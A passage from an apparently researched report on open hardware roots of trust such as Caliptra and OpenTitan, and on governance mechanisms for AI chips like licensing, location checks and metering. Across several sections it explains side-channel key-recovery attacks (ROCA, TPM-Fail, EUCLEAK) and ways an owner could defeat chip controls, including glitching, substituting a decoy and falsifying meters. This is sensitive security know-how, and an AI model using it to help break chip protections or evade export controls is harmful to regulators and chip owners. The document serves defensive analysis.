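Owners can repair the runtime flaws by installing new firmware, but this does not fix flaws in the ROM. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM version 2.1.2 as unaffected. A chip manufactured with 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 will keep the flaw permanently, though its maker could make the attack harder by restricting which memory the second processor can write to. Few chips are likely to contain the faulty ROM, because Caliptra 2.1 was less than a year old when the project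 published the advisory.

The Caliptra team seems to have met the 90-day limit in OpenPRoT's version of the policy. It published the two June advisories 76 and 68 days after reserving their CVE numbers, and the August ones after 56 days, although it may have received the original reports before reserving the numbers.

Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team found both of the June flaws. The public records name no finder for the other three. None of the records mentions an AI tool or formal verification, but either may have been used, since records normally credit people rather than methods. Nvidia is one of Caliptra's founders, and its discoveries show that a company planning to depend on the design has good reason to attack it first.

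No comparable series of advisories for OpenTitan had appeared by early December 2026. Its firmware may have fewer flaws, or fewer people may have looked for them.

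## Whether an open design is safer against side channels

A short list of known flaws can mean a design is sound or that few people have examined it. Supporters of open hardware argue that publishing a design leads more people to examine it. Google says OpenTitan's methods allow its chips to be "transparent and independently verifiable", and CHIPS Alliance says open development helps Caliptra "avoid pitfalls and common mistakes".

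Publishing a design makes the finished chip leak less only if five things are true:

1. Outsiders can inspect the parts of the design that determine leakage.
2. Some of them have the skill and time to do it well.
3. They find the flaws before the chip goes to the factory.
4. The fixes reach the chips that people buy.
5. The manufactured chip matches the published design.

If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

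### Three flaws in closed products

Closed security chips have a longer record than open ones because they have been on sale for decades. Outside researchers found three serious flaws in widely used closed products by studying how they behaved. Nemec, Sys and colleagues described ROCA in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues published *TPM-FAIL* in 2019, and Roche published *EUCLEAK* in 2024. All three flaws affected TPMs (Trusted Platform Modules), which hold keys and sign for a computer, either as a separate chip or as firmware.

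| | ROCA | TPM-Fail | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Predictable structure in RSA keys, not a side channel | Signing time depends on a secret | Electromagnetic emissions reveal a secret calculation |
| Product | Infineon's RSA library | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip | Infineon's ECDSA library |
| What the attacker needs | The public key | The time each signature takes | A few minutes of measurements close to the chip |
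| Time unnoticed | At least 5 years | Unclear | About 14 years |
| Certification | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ | For the STMicroelectronics chip, FIPS 140-2 level 2 and Common Criteria EAL4+ | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 |

EAL is an overall Common Criteria grade, and AVA_VAN is one part of it.

ROCA is a mistake in how the chip generates keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can work out the primes has the private key. Infineon's library built each prime, probably to save time, as

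p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes and only k and a are random. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only about 99 bits of randomness. The formula also leaves a visible pattern. An ordinary large prime divided by 11 can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, but Infineon's primes leave only 1 or 10. Nemec and colleagues worked out the formula from patterns like this in keys they had exported from the chips. Their web page, *ROCA* (2017), puts the cost of breaking a 2048-bit key at $20,000 to $40,000 and gives about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys.

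ROCA is evidence that secrecy can hide a design mistake, but not evidence of how well closed chips suppress leakage. Infineon's formula resembles a method published by Joye and Paillier, but theirs uses a random value instead of the constant 65537 and does not have the flaw. A cryptographer who could read Infineon's code would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

TPM-Fail exploits a timing side channel in two TPMs, one from STMicroelectronics and one from Intel. Both signed slightly faster when k, the fresh secret number in an ECDSA signature, began with a run of zeros. An attacker can keep the fastest signatures and assume that k began with zeros in each. If k began with eight zero bits, the signature gives the attacker eight bits of information. Thirty-five such signatures give 280 bits, slightly more than the 256 bits of the private key, and a known mathematical method can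 then recover the key. Moghimi and colleagues needed 40,000 signatures from the STMicroelectronics chip, which took about 80 minutes to collect, although the chip's certification was supposed to cover timing attacks. They also recovered a key from Intel's TPM over a network by timing connections to a server, an attack they estimate needs about 44,000 signatures and five hours.

EUCLEAK exploits the step in ECDSA that calculates k⁻¹. Infineon's algorithm for this step takes longer for some numbers than for others, and the chip's emissions show how long each part takes. Infineon multiplied k by a random mask before the calculation, but the mask apparently had only 32 bits, so an attacker can try all four billion or so possibilities. Roche recovered the private key from a YubiKey, a widely used login token, and thinks equipment costing about €10,000 would be enough.

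### What the evaluators could see

Lack of access may not explain why evaluators missed these flaws. According to Herbst (2024), evaluators of high-security products commonly get detailed descriptions of the countermeasures, specially prepared samples and help from the developer. Roche says they also get the source code. If so, evaluators could have read Infineon's faulty code in about 80 evaluations, but they still approved it.

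Nemec and colleagues, by contrast, say that Infineon supplied its RSA library only in compiled form, even for certification. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the 2015 certification report they cite covers a chip with both the RSA and the elliptic-curve libraries. They may be describing what customers received. If the evaluators also received only compiled code, nobody outside Infineon had read the source code that generated the keys.

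Evaluators may also have recognized Infineon's inversion algorithm and thought it safe. LibreSSL, an open-source cryptography library, used the same general algorithm to protect against side channels. Roche quotes Aldaya and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that the algorithm was safe, to the best of their knowledge, because nobody had published an attack on it. Anyone could read LibreSSL's code, but that did not lead to the discovery of the attack, so reviewers can miss a leak in open code if nobody yet knows how to exploit it.

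Evaluators also have limited time. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says that testing a new chip for AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months. Evaluators have to cover every cryptographic service and interface in that time. Roche's project took two years, with long pauses, and concentrated on one signature algorithm. Roche found nothing in the main elliptic-curve calculation, moved on to the inversion, and at one point gave up.

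These cases weaken the claim that access to a design is enough to expose its flaws, and they show that an open project can't count on volunteers to replace paid evaluators. A company that wants a certificate has to pay for several months of testing, but nobody has to review a public repository. An open design can have both public review and paid evaluation, as OpenTitan intends.

### What secrecy gains

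NXP, which makes closed security chips, lists "hard to reverse engineer circuitry" among its hardware countermeasures, alongside sensors, shields and added noise. The reasoning is that an attacker who does not know how a chip works must spend time finding out. No fuller public defence of secrecy from a chipmaker had been found by early December 2026.

Roche's experience supports NXP's reasoning. Before attacking the YubiKey, Roche had to find a smartcard with a similar Infineon chip that would accept chosen keys, and then infer the algorithm from the card's emissions. Having the source code would have made much of this work unnecessary.

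But the secrecy that slowed attackers also slowed researchers who would have reported the flaw. In 2019, Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM took varying amounts of time to make ECDSA signatures. They tested whether the variation revealed anything about the nonce k and found nothing they could use. The cause may have been the inversion that Roche attacked five years later, but they could not easily trace it without the code.

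Common Criteria gives manufacturers credit for secrecy, which raised the product in Saarinen's scoring example by one AVA_VAN level. An open project such as OpenPRoT, whose *Threat Model* rates an attacker's knowledge of its design as "public (open source)", gets no such credit. Nemec and colleagues object that crediting secrecy "rewards" it, and want certification bodies to favour open designs.

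Secrecy deserves some credit, because the score is meant to measure how hard an attack is, and finding out how a chip works is part of the difficulty. But it helps most against the first attacker, and much less once someone has published the method. In Saarinen's example, the points for restricted design information all come from working out the attack for the first time. For repeating it on another device, ENISA tells evaluators to assume that the attacker already has a script with the necessary background information. That assumption can become realistic quickly. Roche published EUCLEAK in September 2024, and before the end of the year someone had asked NCC Group to reproduce it, according to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025).

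### What outsiders and attackers gain from open RTL

Open RTL has helped outsiders find problems much earlier. Saarinen presented leaks in the first protected version of Adams Bridge two weeks after its release, and could name the clock cycle and signal responsible for each. Roche needed two years to explain a leak in a chip that had been on sale for over a decade. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of openness, because Roche recovered keys and Saarinen did not, but having the source code still saves a lot of work.

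Outside researchers noticed a weakness in OpenTitan's original AES random number generator, and lowRISC replaced the generator before manufacture. This is the clearest case of an open design making a chip safer, but the researchers were already working with lowRISC, so it was not a chance discovery by a stranger.

Publication can also give outsiders unexplained results to investigate. Caliptra's published test results, for example, include high readings for what appears to be the calculation of k⁻¹, the operation at fault in EUCLEAK. Anyone who doubts the developers' conclusion that the circuit does not leak can study the circuit and repeat the test, an opportunity Infineon's customers did not have.

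An attacker can read the same published design, see which calculations are masked and which are only shuffled, and so know where to measure. The attacker can also load the RTL onto an FPGA and practise with known keys, whereas Roche had to look for a similar product.

A flaw that Saarinen reported in Adams Bridge shows both effects. When the accelerator rejected certain malformed signatures early, it returned 64 zero bytes. Firmware was supposed to compare the returned bytes with part of the signature, so a forged signature with zeros in that part could have matched for any message. The Caliptra team had added a firmware check against this in March 2025, two months before Saarinen's talk. But Saarinen pointed out that the check appeared to have no protection against fault injection. An attacker can read the public code to find which comparison to disturb.

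Whether an open design helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on when someone finds a flaw. Before manufacture, defenders can fix the circuit, and attackers have no product to attack. After manufacture, defenders may be able to do little, and an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it. Openness is therefore most useful when skilled people review the RTL before the project freezes it.

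### The gap between the RTL and the chip

The published RTL describes only part of what determines leakage. CHIPS Alliance leaves each integrator to handle physical design, analog circuits, certification, the foundry's components, and testing and initialization after manufacture. The integrator can keep its choices private.

| Part of the process | How it can affect leakage |
|---|---|
| Synthesis, which turns RTL into gates | Design tools can merge or reorder operations that keep masked shares apart |
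| Layout | Neighbouring wires affect each other's signals, so the power use of two shares can become linked |
| Power delivery | The supply network and its capacitors affect how much of the block's signal reaches the outside |
| Fuses | The circuit that reads a secret from the fuses can leak, and some kinds of fuse are easier to inspect under a microscope |
| Analog parts | A poor noise source makes masks more predictable, and poor sensors miss attempts at fault injection |

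Two companies could therefore use identical RTL and sell chips that take very different numbers of traces to attack. The GHASH leak that Caliptra's developers blamed on an FPGA design tool may be an example of this effect.

An integrator might not be allowed to publish its layout, because a layout usually contains the foundry's confidential designs. Outsiders can therefore inspect the masking scheme but not the physical properties it depends on, so the first of the five conditions is only partly met.

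#### Checking that a chip matches its source

A buyer also cannot easily confirm that a chip contains the published circuit. The direct method is to open the chip, remove it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the gates. This destroys the sample and provides no direct evidence about any other chip. The buyer would then have to compare the reconstructed gates with the published RTL, probably without the manufacturer's list of gates, even though design tools rearrange the logic when they convert RTL into gates.

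Attestation cannot show whether a chip's circuits match the open design, because it covers only the chip's firmware and configuration. A chip with altered circuits could sign the same statement. Functional tests would not reveal missing masking either.

CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt Caliptra's code "as-is, without modification", but outsiders have to trust that they did. Google says anyone can buy OpenTitan from a partner or have it manufactured independently. Companies that order the chip directly have more control over what goes into it, but few can afford to, and those that can still have to trust the foundry. Google's phrase "independently verifiable" is accurate for OpenTitan's RTL but too strong for a finished chip.

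A buyer who cannot confirm that a chip's gates match the published RTL can still measure the chip's side-channel leakage. If a sample shows no leakage in ten million traces, that is useful evidence even if the gates differ from the RTL. An open design makes these measurements easier because the buyer knows which operations to test and can run them one at a time with public test software. The measurements would not find a deliberately hidden circuit that stays inactive during the test.

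### Flaws found after manufacture

A flaw in a chip's design can become hard to fix long before customers see the chip. OpenTitan froze Earl Grey's RTL almost three years before Google announced the first Chromebooks with it, so anyone who waited to examine a chip from a Chromebook would have been too late to change the design. Firmware can sometimes work around a flaw found that late, but fixing the circuits requires a new chip.

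Closed products have the same difficulty. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own cryptography library in May 2024, but customers cannot update the firmware of keys they already own. Roche says most affected Infineon chips cannot receive an update either. Some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency needed new certificates for updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

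Owners can sometimes replace the keys instead of the chip. Nemec and colleagues found that 55% of 130,152 sampled Estonian identity cards had keys vulnerable to ROCA. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017, less than three weeks after the public announcement, and issued new certificates. Replacing the keys is less useful against a side channel, because the same chip may leak the new key. Nemec and colleagues found no fault in how the library generated elliptic-curve keys, and suggested them as one alternative for devices affected by ROCA. But Infineon's ECDSA code already contained the flaw that Roche later exploited, although that attack requires physical access.

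An open design does help once someone has found a flaw, because outsiders can check which versions are affected and whether the repair works. Roche concluded that all Infineon security chips with the library were vulnerable, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. Infineon offered Roche a TPM with the corrected library, but Roche declined because the fix would be hard to verify without the source code. With Caliptra or OpenTitan, anyone can read the corrected RTL, but they still have to rely on the manufacturer to know whether a particular chip contains it.

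### What evidence would settle the question

The three closed cases show that a flaw can survive both secrecy and repeated certification, but not that open chips leak less. People have used closed security chips in huge numbers for decades, while the first Chromebooks with OpenTitan appeared only in 2026. The cases also include only published flaws. A fair comparison would require knowing how many similar flaws remain in each kind of chip and how hard people have looked for them.

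A controlled experiment could measure the effect of access to the RTL. Engineers could insert known masking mistakes into a design, such as a reused random bit or a missing register, and manufacture test chips. They would give some teams the chips and the RTL, and other teams only the chips. All teams would have the same equipment and time. The engineers would then count how many mistakes each team found and how many keys it recovered. Openness would look beneficial if access to the RTL helped teams find many more mistakes but recover only a few more keys.

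Finished products need a separate comparison. One laboratory could test several open and closed chips with the same trace limit and publish the measurements, including those from failed attacks. Caliptra would suit this study because several companies are building the same block into different chips. If all of them leaked at the same step, the likely cause would be the shared RTL, whereas a leak in only one would more likely come from that company's synthesis, layout or power supply, which outsiders cannot inspect.

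## What governance keys on an AI chip would have to do

A side-channel leak matters only if the chip holds a secret, and some rules about AI chips could work without the chip holding one. A chip needs a private key to sign reports of its identity, location or workload, but it needs only the sender's public key to check the signature on a licence or firmware update.

### Secret keys and public keys

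The danger with the regulator's public key is that a chip's owner could replace it with their own and then sign their own licences. An attacker gains nothing by measuring the chip's power use while it checks a signature, because the public key isn't secret.

| Function | Key on the chip | What an attacker would try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the chip's identity | Private | Copy the key and impersonate the chip |
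| Report its location | Private | Answer from the approved place with a decoy |
| Report how much it has computed | Private | Sign a false total |
| Let only approved chips work together | Private, plus temporary encryption keys | Connect an unapproved chip |
| Check an operating licence | Regulator's public key | Replace the key or make the chip skip the check |
| Check a firmware update | Manufacturer's public key | Load firmware that lacks the restrictions |

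CHIPS Alliance makes the same distinction for Caliptra. It lists side channels among the threats to the UDS and the private identity keys. For the keys that authenticate firmware, it requires only integrity, and the threat it lists is glitching, a form of fault injection that masking would not prevent. The recommended defences are to repeat critical decisions and to check fuse values for errors before using them.

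### A licence check with no secret on the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, proposed that AI chips should stop working without an up-to-date operating licence. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, described the same idea that month, calling it offline licensing. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update.

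In Petrie's design, a licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip handles it as follows:

1. It checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
2. It checks the regulator's signature with a public key in its firmware. The manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects that key against changes.
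3. It records the licence number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts down as it works, and at zero it stops until it receives another licence.

None of these steps uses a secret, so a side-channel attack would give the owner nothing. The owner would have to try something else, such as loading old firmware, tampering with the meter, glitching the signature check, or restoring the chip's memory to its state before it used a licence. Recording used licences in fuses prevents the last of these, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per licence and one licence a week, 100 bits would last less than two years.

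In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a random request each time it starts, and the regulator signs it. This also works without a secret key on the chip, but an owner who could make the random number generator repeat itself could reuse an old signature.

The most valuable secret in either version is the regulator's private key, which never needs to be on a chip. Anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts its signatures, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

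A regulator may still want evidence from the chip. Owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, or claim to have installed the licensing firmware when they have not. Petrie would have the chip attest that it has used its licences and can no longer run the old firmware, which does require a private key. If the chip left the factory with the licence check, an owner who stole that key could hide a stockpile, but the chip would still stop when the licences ran out. An older chip that needs an update to get the check is more vulnerable, because an owner with the key could keep the old firmware and falsely attest that the chip can no longer run it.

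### Why location and usage reports need one

To check a chip's location, a server sends it an unpredictable number and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

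The timing, however, locates whatever device has the key. A cheap computer near the server could use a copy of the key to answer while the real chip works in another country. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a serious weakness, because someone with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope.

They propose identifying the chip by its manufacturing variations instead. In their test, a GPU's parallel units all try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's responses to many random seeds before selling it, and a server could later request one of those responses. Among 24 Nvidia H200s, a single response identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two responses did so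 every time.

That is a small sample, and Tee and Happel still need to show that the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes. Another difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of optical fibre in each direction.

This kind of fingerprint also cannot replace a key for usage reports. It shows that the chip is present, but the owner could attach any usage total to it. A signature ties the total to the chip, as long as only the chip has the key. Even then, the chip will sign a wrong total if the meter supplies one.

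### The owner as the adversary

A cloud company normally wants the root of trust in its servers to work, because it protects the company and its customers from everyone else. Under a governance rule, the chip's owner may want it to fail. The owner already has the chip, so they don't have to intercept a delivery or break into a data center to attack it. They can attach a probe for months, restart the chip as often as they like and buy spares to practice on. They can also open the package, a kind of attack that Caliptra's threat model excludes.

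A recent smuggling case suggests how much effort some owners might make. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China illegally. One allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. If smugglers also had copies of the chips' private keys, a computer beside the replicas could use them to pass an electronic check too.

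Some of Caliptra's protections also rely on the owner's cooperation. CHIPS Alliance requires both the vendor and the owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. This stops a vendor from changing a customer's machines without permission, but it also lets an owner refuse to sign an update that adds a licence check. A regulator could reject attestations from the old firmware, but could not make the chip install the new version.

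*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect not to be caught, from overt ones. A company evading domestic rules would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees and tamper with only as many devices as it could explain away. A state secretly violating a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. A state that openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands and would not care whether inspectors noticed the damage.

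An attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal an AI model, but could have to modify thousands or millions of chips to escape a licensing scheme. Giving each chip its own signing key offers similar protection if the attacker must repeat the extraction for every chip, though an obfuscation key shared by a whole class of chips would weaken it.

### What the proposals require of the hardware

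CNAS's example architecture puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any required licence were up to date. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes thousands of small blocks within the chip that each check for authorization, because an attacker might defeat a firmware mechanism at a single point.

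The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne describe. It adds a "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator's work, signs statements about it and can enforce rules. A protective enclosure surrounds both. The proposals differ greatly in how much physical protection they require:

| Proposal | Root of trust | Protection against physical attack |
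|---|---|---|
| CNAS | A dedicated security module | Depends on the setting: tamper evidence where inspectors can visit, and eventually tamper-proofing |
| Petrie | Security hardware already on chips such as Nvidia's H100 | Nothing new at first, to be followed by more secure hardware |
| Avellar and Grunewald, for location checks | The chip's existing attestation | Inspections when the results look suspicious |
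| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | Thousands of blocks within the AI chip | No single block whose failure unlocks the chip |
| Petrie and Aarne | A guarantee processor, with OpenTitan, Caliptra and TROPIC01 cited as open-source options | Resistance to side channels and glitching, plus an enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it |

TROPIC01 is a security chip from Tropic Square. Petrie and Aarne think existing security processors could meet "at least a minimal version" of their requirements. This is much weaker than an endorsement of Caliptra or OpenTitan.

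For checking past behaviour, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because inspectors would notice if someone had opened many of them. Promises about future use need an enclosure that responds to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that wipes the private signing key and can also disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Wiping the key alone prevents false reports but does not stop the chip from computing, so it would not deter a state that had already stopped reporting.

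An enclosure would also keep electromagnetic probes away from the root of trust. But power still has to enter, and an attacker could measure it from outside the enclosure. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably break the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

Other checks could make up for some weaknesses in the chip. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the chip as one layer of verification among several. The others include devices outside the chip, such as network taps and analog sensors, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

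### The law and the products in late 2026

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, was not known to have become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Congress was negotiating the bill in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill and expected to release the final text in December.

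The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". But the definition includes software, firmware and physical measures as well as hardware, and periodic on-site audits are one of the options. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without requiring a hardened key on any chip.

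Industry has given conflicting answers on whether location checks are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed, though never in writing, that the company could implement the measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Lawmakers were considering this bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the defence bill.

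Current rules rely more on records than on keys. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US export-control agency requires data centers with "validated end user" status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Nvidia already sells part of what a location check would need. Its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can attest to their firmware and to whether confidential computing is switched on, and customers can verify this attestation through Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to locate chips through mobile networks, notes that the attestation does not cover physical location. Nvidia also offers optional fleet telemetry, which can report whether a chip is in an authorized region but leaves enforcement to others. Avellar and Grunewald report that a prototype of delay-based location checks has run on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version. Intel and AMD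 processors can also attest to the software environment they are running.

Avellar and Grunewald think delay-based checks could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had estimated two to four years for the same method. The shorter estimate is plausible for a check that uses existing keys, but those keys may not withstand attacks by a determined owner. Tee and Happel say Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks.

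Only some details of the root of trust behind these features are public. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, a device called CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start and prevents a return to older versions. The 2025 survey of verification mechanisms concludes that this rollback protection is probably not secure enough for governance. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but by early December 2026 no public statement had surfaced that its GPUs use Caliptra for attestation.

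### What Caliptra and OpenTitan would still need

Caliptra and OpenTitan already perform the functions that governance shares with ordinary server security:

| Function | What the two designs provide | What a governance scheme would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Private keys and certificates | Evidence that the keys can withstand an owner with a laboratory |
| Location | Signatures on a server's random number | Trusted servers and a connection with a short, predictable delay |
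| Usage | Signatures on data from the rest of the chip | A meter the owner cannot alter |
| Licensing | Signature checks | A regulator's key, a protected record of used licences and a way to stop the accelerator |
| Firmware updates | Signature checks | A way to make an unwilling owner install them |

CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra is meant for data-center GPUs, among other devices, but describes Caliptra's scope as "deliberately minimalistic". The stated goals cover identity, measurement, firmware updates and recovery, but not metering, licensing or trusted time. Fraunhofer AISEC's list of OpenTitan's core services also omits all three.

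Caliptra is fast enough to sign location challenges. It needs 1.8 milliseconds for a P-384 signature, which would add at most 270 km to the estimated distance if the server did not account for the delay. The software and networks between Caliptra and the server would probably cause longer and less predictable delays.

Metering is a bigger gap, because Caliptra mostly signs measurements that other parts of the chip supply. CHIPS Alliance's threat model lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat but gives no mitigation. A usage total would have the same weakness unless the designer also protected the counters and their connection to Caliptra. The weakness would be worse with a separate OpenTitan chip, because the readings would have to cross the circuit board.

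A licence that expires on a set date needs a clock that the owner cannot stop or turn back. Petrie avoids the need for one by counting clock cycles. Alternatively, the chip could send a random number to a time server and check the signed reply using only the server's public key. An owner could delay or block the replies, so the chip would have to request the time regularly and stop working if it received no answer.

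Control over the accelerator is the hardest function to add. When built into its larger subsystem, Caliptra authorizes the firmware for the rest of the chip, so a designer could make it refuse to start the chip without a licence. Stopping a chip that is already running requires a separate connection to the compute units. Petrie and Aarne would place the guarantee processor on the path that carries data and instructions into the accelerator, possibly by replacing the network card.

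The guarantee processor would have to do far more computation than a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the GPU's computing power. They would also like the processor to be able to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main processing units. Caliptra could check the processor's firmware and certify its keys, but at less than one square millimetre, Caliptra is too small to do the processor's work itself.

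## Whether governance keys belong in one hardened block

The designer of an AI chip with private governance keys has to decide where to put them. One option is to keep them all in a single root of trust, such as Caliptra. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. A designer can protect and review a small core better than a large chip.
2. Masking is costly, so it makes sense to pay for it in one place.
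3. Keys in several places give an attacker several targets.

All three are at least partly true, but each faces a serious objection.

### A small core is easier to protect, but one flaw exposes everything

Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated governance processor is much easier to audit than a whole accelerator because it is smaller and simpler, speed matters less, and its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Caliptra's subsystem has roughly 6.6 million transistors, assuming four per logic gate, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, about 12,000 times as many.

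*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares a single enclosed processor with thousands of small blocks spread across the chip. The enclosed processor is easier to harden because designers can concentrate all their defenses on one perimeter, but it is also a single point of failure. An attacker who extracted Caliptra's unique device secret (UDS) could sign false reports of a chip's firmware, location and usage. An attacker who took over the firmware would not need to extract anything, because the firmware can request signatures from the block. A regulator might treat location and usage reports as independent evidence even though one flaw could falsify both.

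A small core also tends to grow. In SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, written soon after the 2022 announcement, Microsoft's Bryan Kelly describes good security technologies "getting compromised by other great ideas from management", and he wanted to keep Caliptra "very clean and lean". Since then the project has added a second processor and drive encryption, and four of the five flaws it published in mid-2026 concerned the new subsystem. Metering, licensing and trusted time would add more firmware. The first premise therefore supports using a single block only if that block does very little.

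### Paying for masking once can spread the same flaw everywhere

Even with the countermeasures that enlarge Adams Bridge, one copy of Caliptra's subsystem would use only about 0.008% of an H100's transistors, but 10,000 copies would use 82%.

This saving applies only to circuits that handle secrets. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that 10,000 licence-checking blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. They can be so small because they check signatures with a public key and need no masking. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add masking and glitch detectors. The masking objection applies to a variant whose blocks hold secret AES keys, but even the public-key version might need glitch detectors.

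Companies save more by sharing one protected design. CHIPS Alliance wants them to adopt Caliptra unchanged, and SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centers. A flaw in the design would then affect competing companies' chips at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several protections that look separate. The ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities spread in a similar way, through libraries that Infineon used in many products.

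A common-mode failure would leave a regulator with few options, because switching suppliers would not help if both used the same block. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that removing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

An error in Caliptra's ROM would affect every company's chip in the same way, whereas the strength of a side-channel leak would vary between companies' chips. Differences between manufacturers therefore give some protection against leakage but almost none against logic errors.

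When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. A backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture could affect an entire production run. Caliptra's public RTL would not reveal a backdoor added at the factory.

### Fewer keys to steal, but other ways around the block

If any of several keys can vouch for a chip, an attacker will choose the one with the weakest protection. Moving them all into the best-protected block removes the easier targets. But a chip's owner may not need a key at all. What the owner wants is a false report or an unrestricted chip, and there are other ways to get either:

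- **False readings.** If the meter sends Caliptra a wrong total, Caliptra will sign it with a genuine key.
- **Substitution.** The owner can leave a genuine chip where the regulator expects it and do the work on another.
- **Changes after a check.** The ROM flaw that Caliptra disclosed in August 2026 could have let an attacker change firmware after the chip had verified it.
- **An ignored refusal.** If the root of trust permits the accelerator to run by means of a single signal, an owner who can force that signal does not need a licence.

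Side-channel hardening does not stop any of these methods. Cheating costs only as much as the cheapest method that works. Suppose extracting a key costs $50,000 per chip and falsifying the meter costs $2,000. If better masking raised the cost of extraction to $500,000, cheating would still cost $2,000.

Spreading the licence checks across the chip helps against a forced signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes making each block responsible for a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. That would take thousands of successful attacks, whereas an attacker usually needs only one.

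A designer can therefore reasonably keep secrets together, because extra copies give an attacker more chances to steal them. The designer can still spread checks out, which creates more work if the attacker has to defeat them all.

### Two blocks instead of one

The same distinction decides whether a second root of trust helps. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any one block, and each block is out of service 1% of the time. If the blocks fail independently, the results are:

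| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker succeeds | Chance that an honest chip cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 10% | 1% |
| Two blocks, both signatures required | 1% | 2% |
| Two blocks, either signature accepted | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three blocks, any two signatures required | 2.8% | 0.03% |

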